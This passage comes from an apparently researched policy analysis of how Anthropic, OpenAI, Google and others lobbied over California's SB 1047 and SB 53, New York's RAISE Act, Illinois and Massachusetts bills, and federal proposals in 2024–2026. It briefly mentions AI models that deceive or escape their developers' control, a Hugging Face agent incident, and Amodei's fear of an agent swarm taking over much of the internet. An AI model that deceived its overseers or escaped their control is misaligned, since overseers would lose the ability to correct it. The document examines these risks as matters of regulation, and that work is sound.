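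But the incident probably didn't cause the letter. A statement with more than a thousand signatures is hard to organise in a week, and its argument is based on the automation of research. More likely, employees and executives were seeing the same acceleration inside the same companies, and the incident then made it easier to discuss publicly.

The letter could still have made a difference by giving each lab better reason to think the others might cooperate, since senior people at competing labs had signed the same text. An executive who privately favours a slowdown may otherwise stay quiet for fear that rivals will press ahead. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. OpenAI as a company also said, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier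 Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might one day need to slow AI development and that it hoped to help the government develop the tools to do so. This was close to what the employees had asked for. Amodei borrowed the letter's title for his essay and linked to it.

If employees did push Amodei from wanting the option of a slowdown to wanting one now, it is more plausible that Coxon's resignation did so than the letter. Coxon resigned less than a week before the essay came out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. That would worry any chief executive who depends on those staff. But Amodei may have been working on the essay for weeks by then, and his employees' views were not among the two things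 he said had convinced him. An early draft, or an account from someone who helped with the essay, could settle whether employees changed his mind.

### A seat at the table

Many people who work at a lab because they care about safety believe the job gives them influence they couldn't have elsewhere. They reason that others will build powerful AI even if careful people refuse to, and that a leading lab understands the technology better than governments do and officials listen to it. If the people running that lab take catastrophic risks seriously, they can use that access to ask for adequate rules. Hashim says this has been a large part of Anthropic's stated strategy for years.

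Amodei's preferred version is the "race to the top", in which a leading lab takes a precaution and still succeeds commercially, making it harder for competitors to call it impractical. Safety frameworks spread from Anthropic to its rivals and then into law, which gives this some support. Replying to Calvin in October 2026, Amodei said he had learned repeatedly that the approach works far better for a company at the frontier.

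In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei also argued that Anthropic had often put safety ahead of its commercial interests. He said that the company played a key role in SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. His other examples include strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model, and support for export controls. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice.

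The theory can justify almost any compromise, which is a weakness. A lab can always defend weakening a safety commitment or opposing a law by saying it must stay at the frontier to have influence later. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". To make the theory testable, a lab would have to say in advance which rules it would support even if it lost its lead as a result.

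Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in 2024 and led a research infrastructure team, saw this reasoning inside the company. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he says he still believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But employees who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. It disturbed Zarkesh that the company needed such a strong case before it would risk falling behind. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable.

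The leaked federal bill also shows what Anthropic asked for when it had lawmakers' attention. Hashim concluded that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Cimino said the company would revise the bill's preemption language, but only after safety advocates had publicly attacked it. If researchers inside Anthropic objected earlier, they did not stop the company from circulating the bill.

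### Does commercial pressure decide?

Zarkesh's account could be true even if nobody at Anthropic were greedy. Others think financial pressure would determine what a lab asks for, whatever its staff believed. A frontier model costs so much to train that a lab depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who expect a return. If the lab gave up its lead for safety, they could back a less cautious competitor. The lab can safely support rules that would change little, such as a requirement to publish what it already does, but it will resist rules that could stop it from releasing a profitable model. It may never need to order its policy staff to take these positions, because people who want to keep their jobs and shares can work out which proposals are unwelcome.

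Anthropic is now under more of this pressure. It raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It has grown from a small group of mostly safety-minded researchers to more than 5,000 employees. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

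The commercial argument explains why labs have found it easier to accept disclosure than binding limits. It can also explain Amodei's call for a slowdown, though less easily. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in the lead could favour such a plan out of fear of catastrophe, self-interest, or both, so the proposal is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic is stronger evidence because it binds the company whether or not its rivals follow, though it doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down.

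The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company's claim to be different. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) says the company's branding is at odds with its attempt to consolidate power. The center also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026).

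More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who works on preventing AI catastrophe. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. This range of signers is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond its usual opponents. But they could sign without agreeing on what Anthropic had done wrong. An advocate of strict rules can call its lobbying self-serving because the company asks for too little regulation, and an accelerationist can say the same because it asks for any at all. Few of the signers are likely to know first-hand how the company decides its policy positions.

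Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei answered the more basic question of whether to build such systems. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. Because many companies can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal who does it and how.

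### Should safety researchers leave?

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, thinks safety researchers do too little good by staying at frontier labs. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (October 2026), he told lab researchers that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. The chief executives face pressure from shareholders and from one another, and Bengio doesn't expect adequate regulation in time, even though the companies are asking for it. He also described dismissing warnings about his own field for years, and he now thinks he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

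Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he also told his readers that LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, needed people like them. He therefore has an interest in their decision, but he can also offer them somewhere to do safety research outside the race.

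Most of the researchers who remain don't claim that their companies are safe. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a comment published with the July letter, called the situation a "deadly race" that no one is willing to leave unilaterally, and said that companies must slow down together. Joe Benton, who worked under Hubinger until August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that researchers who quit may be replaced by less conscientious people, while those who stay may take part in enormous harm.

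The writer Scott Alexander offered a fuller defence of staying in *Against SURA* (2026). He would prefer a global pause on AI development, and thinks people should work hard for one. In case it never comes, he wants companies that take safety seriously to be in the lead, with the best possible safety teams. They could then stop shortly before building superintelligence, and use whatever lead they had over less careful rivals to work on making it safe. If all the safety-minded employees had quit by then, nobody would be left to carry out this plan.

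Alexander and Bengio disagree partly about whether such a company would stop when the time came. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, but in February it dropped its broader commitment to pause, and Zarkesh's experience suggests it would find reasons not to give up its lead. Alexander's argument is also mainly about technical work, so a researcher could accept it and still doubt that staying gives them much say in what the company asks of Congress.

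Benton chose to leave the lab and said he would join METR. He thinks the public won't support restraint unless it can see what is happening inside the labs, since a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He wants more than California's SB 53 requires: stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, safety frameworks that meet a minimum standard, and independent checks that companies follow them.

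## What happened when labs and safety advocates disagreed over state laws?

Safety advocates have helped win laws in California, New York and Illinois that make large frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. None of these laws is as strict as the bill the advocates first sponsored, California's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Legislators in California and New York also dropped outside audits after industry pressure. Illinois adopted audits in July 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two labs have since disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal for independent tests of the models themselves.

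### SB 1047 and the amendments Anthropic wanted

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three co-sponsors. Two were safety advocates, the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode. The third, Economic Security Project Action, was a progressive nonprofit that wanted the public to share in AI's benefits. Scott Alexander wrote about the bill on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous supporters. He credits the progressive group with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which the sponsors combined with the safety proposals in a single bill.

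SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised its main duties when it later considered SB 53:

- Before training a model, a developer had to have cybersecurity safeguards, be able to shut the model down completely, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm.
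- Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause such harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- It had to hire an outside auditor to check that it was complying with the law.
- Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

A state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. A developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

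Earlier drafts of the bill gave the state more power. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked the legislature not to let the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, and to hold developers responsible for catastrophes that their carelessness helped to cause. It also opposed creating a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators accepted much of this in August. They removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, unless the danger was imminent, and replaced the agency with the board. But they kept the audits and the duties that applied before training and release.

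OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill after the amendments, as did AI trade groups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Anthropic cautiously supported it, while Elon Musk, some lab employees and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it more firmly. In a poll that both sides had worded together, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. The legislature passed it despite the companies' opposition, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate.

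### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

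Newsom probably objected more to the burden SB 1047 put on labs than to its exclusion of small models. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Three trade associations had already complained that this ignored small developers such as China's DeepSeek, and that Newsom's own experts had warned against thresholds based on company size. The two bills differed most in how much they required of the labs.

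Alexander's less flattering explanation is that Newsom owed favours to wealthy investors who opposed the bill. Ron Conway, one of Newsom's closest allies and biggest donors, gave $200,000 to help him survive a recall campaign in 2021, and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. This suggests that Conway had excellent access to Newsom, but Alexander has no direct evidence that Conway changed his mind.

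### SB 53 and the governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to advise the state on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Supporters of SB 1047 distrusted the choice of Li, who had written an article against the bill and founded a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

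The group's final report, in June 2025, was quite useful to them. It supported public disclosure of risks and safeguards, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. The experts drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. Labs know more than anyone about the risks of their own models, so policymakers need access to that information. The group also advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older technologies such as search engines.

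Wiener used these recommendations in SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. The Center for AI Safety was not a sponsor this time. The bill left out SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its shutdown requirement, its board and its duties for operators of computing clusters. A large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the state sets no standard for how well it must do so.

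SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
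- escaped the control of its developer or user

SB 53 was stricter in the summer of 2025 than when it passed. According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They made these changes, among others:

- They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
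- They let developers keep assessments of the risks from models used inside the company out of public view. Large developers send confidential summaries to the state instead, by default every three months.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. A state department now makes recommendations to the legislature.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which therefore do not cover outside testers and auditors.

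The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late amendments for weakening safeguards that the law's supporters were advertising.

These amendments are strong evidence that industry changed the text of the law. The committee's staff wrote their account within days of the changes, and the trade associations thanked Wiener for recent improvements. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) did not get everything they wanted. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and argued that California's existing whistleblower law was enough.

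The duty to report a deceptive model also survived. Deception by a model is the only kind of critical safety incident that a developer must report even if it has not yet caused harm.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the amendments. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as compliant if they had made certain European or federal commitments. SB 53 includes a narrower version of this idea, which lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept federal laws, regulations or guidance as a substitute if they are at least as strict. Google and Meta are not on the committee's list of supporters and opponents, but both belong to CCIA, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

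Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, including Cuéllar, 2026) points out that California still has important choices to make about how to implement the law. The state's first public summary of incident reports is due in January 2027.

### How New York's RAISE Act came to resemble California's law

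New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. Opponents of AI regulation later spent heavily to defeat the New York bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, in a congressional race. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban Wiener no longer sought in California. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. They could have faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

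Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. New York governors often make deals like this, and the threat of a veto gives them leverage. The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline, but it drops the ban on releasing risky models and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* says the office lacks the necessary expertise.

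New York also dropped an audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that this followed months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Some news reports still describe the act as requiring a single audit, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of Illinois's audits in New York or California. New York only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

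It is hard to divide responsibility for these changes. The companies wanted a weaker act, but Hochul may have had her own reasons to match California, and the two sides negotiated in private. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Illinois requires audits

Illinois's SB 315 has much in common with the California and New York laws, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) identifies its audits as the prominent exception. Every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The law takes effect in January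 2027, but developers do not need frameworks or audits until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. TechNet raised concerns about the audits, and CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. They argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that auditors and developers have until 2028 to prepare, and that an auditor who only checks whether a company kept its promises does not need to decide how safe a model should be.

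The audits are modest for the same reason. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill and called it a huge step forward, but he pointed out that a company can do everything its framework requires and still release a dangerous model. An auditor would also struggle to check the vague promises in many existing frameworks. Wisor also wants outside experts to evaluate the models' risks and judge when a model is ready for release.

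OpenAI's support came after it had opposed SB 1047. By 2026, Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, had told WIRED that the company's policy was now to pass a series of similar state laws (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). In April, another OpenAI representative told an Illinois senate committee that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. Legislators estimate that the three states have about 40% of the American AI market. A company that cannot get a single federal law has good reason to want nearly identical state laws, and it may accept a yearly check of its own promises to get them.

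### Massachusetts divides the labs

The Massachusetts proposal goes beyond what OpenAI was willing to accept. On July 24, 2026, the state senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. Reviewers would assess those risks directly, regardless of what the developer's framework said about them. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Developers would also need a yearly compliance review like the one in Illinois.

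Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI warned that the proposal's reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared Illinois's audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to the bill's negotiators and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, asking them to copy Illinois instead. It later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so developers could not be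 sure what would count as compliance.

Google's objection is stronger here than the trade associations' version was in Illinois, because a reviewer in Massachusetts would have to judge how dangerous a model was, and experts have no agreed standards for that. It is less clear whether OpenAI's concern about delay is justified. The state could not block a release on the basis of a review, so any delay would presumably come from preparing for the review, or from a company's reluctance to release a model just after reviewers had publicly criticised it.

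The disagreement is good evidence that labs do not always lobby as a bloc, but it does not by itself show that Anthropic put safety above its commercial interests. A lab that already gives outside evaluators generous access would find the reviews easier than its rivals would. Anthropic has also cultivated allies in the state. In October, Finegold argued for state action on a stage that carried Anthropic's logo, at an event covered in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026).

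The proposal is not yet law. The House passed its own version of the economic development bill 148 to 2 without any frontier AI provisions, and Governor Maura Healey's original plan had none either. Six legislators, including Finegold, have been negotiating a compromise since July 30. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that they were still deadlocked in early December. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, 2027.

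### Amodei's account and the advocates' account

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a critic with a long post on X defending the company's record on state bills. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei argued that SB 1047 had no chance of becoming law in its original form because the big AI companies hated it far more than they usually hate legislation. He expected a veto unless at least one of them became neutral, and he said Anthropic was still too small to count.

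So he set out to find a compromise. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, sketched several alternative designs, discussed them with Wiener's team and wrote most of Anthropic's letter asking for amendments. He also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. In his view they nearly agreed, but they decided even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic would not weaken it further for them. Anthropic then sent Newsom its letter of cautious support, and Amodei phoned the governor.

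Amodei thinks safety advocates misread the politics. In his view, they pushed a bill that was too strong and turned it into a partisan fight on social media, which unintentionally helped build the anti-regulation coalition that shaped AI policy in 2025 and 2026. He describes most of Anthropic's own work, then and since, as private.

In Alexander's account, advocates remember that a popular, moderate bill passed the legislature fairly easily, and that Governor Newsom, who had rich friends, then vetoed it for reasons nobody believed. Alexander thought the veto would ensure that nothing got regulated. Some of the bill's supporters warned that the tech industry had turned down the best deal it would ever get.

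Later events support Amodei's judgment of what Newsom would sign. The governor vetoed SB 1047 even after Anthropic's amendments, and signed a much milder bill a year later. Alexander predicted wrongly, and so did the supporters who expected the next bill to be harsher. But it is less clear that a neutral lab would have saved the bill in 2024. Musk, who ran xAI, supported SB 1047, and it failed anyway, although xAI may not have been one of the big companies Amodei had in mind. If investors such as Conway mattered most to Newsom, winning over a lab might not have been enough.

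SB 1047 also helped the advocates more than Amodei acknowledges. Newsom set up his working group because of the veto, and SB 53 drew on the group's report. If the advocates had begun with a modest disclosure bill, they might have gotten it passed in 2024, or Newsom might never have taken up the subject.

The evidence for his claim about the coalition is mixed. Andreessen Horowitz did campaign fiercely against SB 1047, and that fight could well have united opponents. But several trade associations also opposed Illinois's much milder bill, which suggests they would have resisted most mandatory rules. Many Republicans voted for the Illinois bill, so SB 1047 did not make state AI safety laws hopelessly partisan.

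The record on SB 53 fits part of Amodei's account. He says that Anthropic had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill, and that compromises were later needed to keep at least one other large AI company neutral. The September amendments look like such a compromise. But Anthropic does not appear to have published its draft, and its letter supporting SB 53 did not mention the audits that legislators had just removed. In the letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Anthropic may have wanted audits and thought it unwise to complain when the bill was about to pass, but only the draft could confirm this.

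Amodei also says that SB 53 allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key role in Illinois. The Utah bill died after the White House opposed it, and the Massachusetts bill is stuck in negotiations. Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, and its representatives attended the signing. But OpenAI supported the bill too, and the Secure AI Project helped write it, so Anthropic's share of the credit is uncertain.

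Critics such as the Center for AI Safety accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. This is true of SB 1047, because Anthropic asked for amendments that gave the state less power. Amodei replies that Anthropic did so to save the bill. Both claims can be true. Newsom vetoed the amended bill, so the amendments did not weaken any law.

Amodei adds that provisions that look self-serving may work better in practice. An agency that can block any model it likes may approve too much because nobody forces it to be rigorous, while one that must defend its decisions in court has to be more careful. He does not name an agency where this has happened, and court review would also give companies more chances to delay decisions. Still, his argument is a reason to judge a lab's amendments by how they would work rather than by how strict they sound.

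### Who changed what

| Provision | Who wanted it | Who opposed it | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Sponsors of SB 1047; authors of the RAISE Act | OpenAI, Google and Meta, in California | None |
| Published safety frameworks | Sponsors of SB 53, Newsom's experts, Anthropic | Trade associations wanted less detail | California, New York and Illinois |
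| Incident reports | Sponsors of SB 53, Newsom's experts, Anthropic | Trade associations wanted flexible deadlines | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Yearly compliance audits | Safety advocates; Anthropic and OpenAI, in Illinois | Trade associations | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Independent risk reviews every 120 days | Finegold, Anthropic | OpenAI, Google | Undecided in Massachusetts |

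Advocates deserve most of the credit for putting these subjects on the agenda. They sponsored both California bills, and the first led to the working group whose advice shaped the second. They were less successful at protecting the strictest provisions, and California's law omits the release ban and audits they had backed.

Newsom and his working group of experts shaped SB 53. The Assembly committee credits the group with two features that the RAISE Act lacked: transparency reports for each released model, and internal channels for employees to report concerns. The group also recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and California now accepts incident reports from the public. In New York, Hochul's negotiations with the legislature brought a stricter bill close to California's law.

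Industry was responsible for much of what legislators removed from SB 53 in September 2025, including the audits and the larger penalties. Apart from the example its safety framework set, Anthropic's clearest contribution to a bill's text was to SB 1047, which never became law.

Illinois's audit requirement is the hardest provision to credit to anyone in particular. Advocates had asked for audits since SB 1047, and a safety group helped shape the Illinois bill. But audit requirements had failed in California and New York, and one succeeded only when two frontier labs endorsed a bill that their industry's trade associations were fighting. Legislators may have insisted on audits and the labs accepted them, or the labs' support may have made it politically safe to vote for the bill. Dated drafts of SB 315 and the labs' private comments on them would help show which happened.

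## What did the labs ask of Washington in 2026, and who was heard?

In 2025 the leading labs mainly advised the White House on how to keep America ahead of China. By mid-2026 they were asking for different forms of regulation. Anthropic wanted the federal government to have the power to block dangerous models, Google wanted a regulator funded by the industry, and OpenAI wanted a stronger government testing centre. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. President Trump preferred self-regulation, and in September six companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement at the White House.

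### From beating China to blocking releases

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI said America's lead over China was narrowing and asked the government to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with a federal testing body. Google also wanted federal law to override state law, and warned that export controls could burden American companies. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, much more electricity for data centres, and government tests of models for national security risks. Anthropic's submission had the most safety content of the three, but even it did not ask for a power to stop a model's release.

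In June 2026, Amodei called for the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they fly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead. He thought disclosure was no longer enough once Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through hacking.

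This was a big change for Anthropic. Two years earlier it had asked California not to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred.

### How the companies' proposals differ

Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of five companies. They had to rely on a 2023 paper for Microsoft, which may no longer reflect what the company wants. The main differences are:

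| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft (2023) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block a release | Yes, for four kinds of risk | Not addressed | No, developers certify their own compliance | Yes, through licences | No, rejects review before release |
| Who tests | Independent evaluators, whom developers could not freely choose | The federal testing centre, CAISI, plus independent auditors | Developers, with yearly outside audits of procedure | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Government sees partly trained models |
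| Who pays | Developers hire the evaluators | Government, by implication, for CAISI | Industry | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transparency | Public frameworks, test results and regular risk reports | Public frameworks and incident reports | Public frameworks, confidential audits | Yearly reports | Says little |
| State laws | Override only if the federal law is at least as strict | State laws as a bridge to a national standard | Federal lead on national security | Criticises the current patchwork | Not stated |

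The blocking power Anthropic proposed would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Lab safety researchers already test for these dangers, so this part of the proposal follows their work closely. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such safeguards are reasonable for any agency with so much power, but they would also protect Anthropic, which was on bad terms with the administration.

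Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Evaluators could have no financial ties to the companies they examined. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The plan would reduce the labs' control over outside testing. It would also add less work for Anthropic than for some rivals, since Anthropic was already publishing risk reports.

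OpenAI wanted to build up CAISI, the Commerce Department body already testing its models by agreement, but did not say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a reviewer objected that the company had listed duties without explaining what would have to be in place first. For example, companies can hardly publish comparable test results until someone has settled on the tests.

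Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the least government oversight. While a model was still in training, Meta would share it with the government and lend technical staff, but officials could not delay its release. Zuckerberg argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could lose America its lead, which had been the labs' main theme in 2025. Early access could help officials prepare for a new model's hacking abilities, but it would not help much if they concluded that the model was too dangerous to release.

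Microsoft's older plan is in some ways the strictest of the five. It calls for a new agency to license the most capable models and the data centres used to train them. Safety researchers were discussing licences at about the same time, but none of the other four companies now asks for them.

On state laws, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its framework, calls for "surgical" preemption that would leave states their power over matters such as child safety and consumer protection. OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws build up to a national standard. Both positions leave much more room for state laws than OpenAI's 2025 request did. By the time the companies took these positions, Congress had failed twice to preempt state AI laws, so the labs could no longer count on a federal law to replace them.

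### Google's industry-funded regulator

In June, Google presented its proposal for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) as a middle way between too much regulation and none (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). FARO would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

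Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes how it would work:

- Every company that has developed a frontier model would become a member. The test could at first be 10^26 training operations, as in several existing laws, until experts had agreed on a standard based on what a model can do.
- Each member would publish a safety framework and could hire an established audit firm to check once a year whether it had followed it.
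- Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had kept to its framework and tested the model properly.
- Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors could examine the models themselves.

A federal department would supervise the FARO and could overrule it. The FARO could also pay market salaries, which would help because government testers have to compete with the labs for staff.

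Google says it drew on the experience of its AI lab, Google DeepMind, in applying the lab's safety framework. The risk thresholds, the matching precautions and the protection of models against theft come from that work. But the proposed standard for a frontier model mentions only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out models that might evade human control, which DeepMind's researchers have included in their framework since 2025. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) criticised the company for deciding which harms would count.

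Other parts mainly protect the developer. The audits, which Walker called voluntary, would be based on a predefined set of documents. The company could fix problems before the auditor finalised the report, and only the FARO would see the result. There are good reasons to keep security weaknesses secret, but they don't justify hiding from the public that a company broke its own safety rules. Industry representatives would also sit on the board, which would have to weigh safety against "speed to market".

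### Amodei's plan to slow down

In September Amodei went beyond testing and asked companies to slow down. After the Hugging Face incident, he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its training methods and report incidents as well as test finished models. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it compared to the practice of placing government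 supervisors inside large banks.

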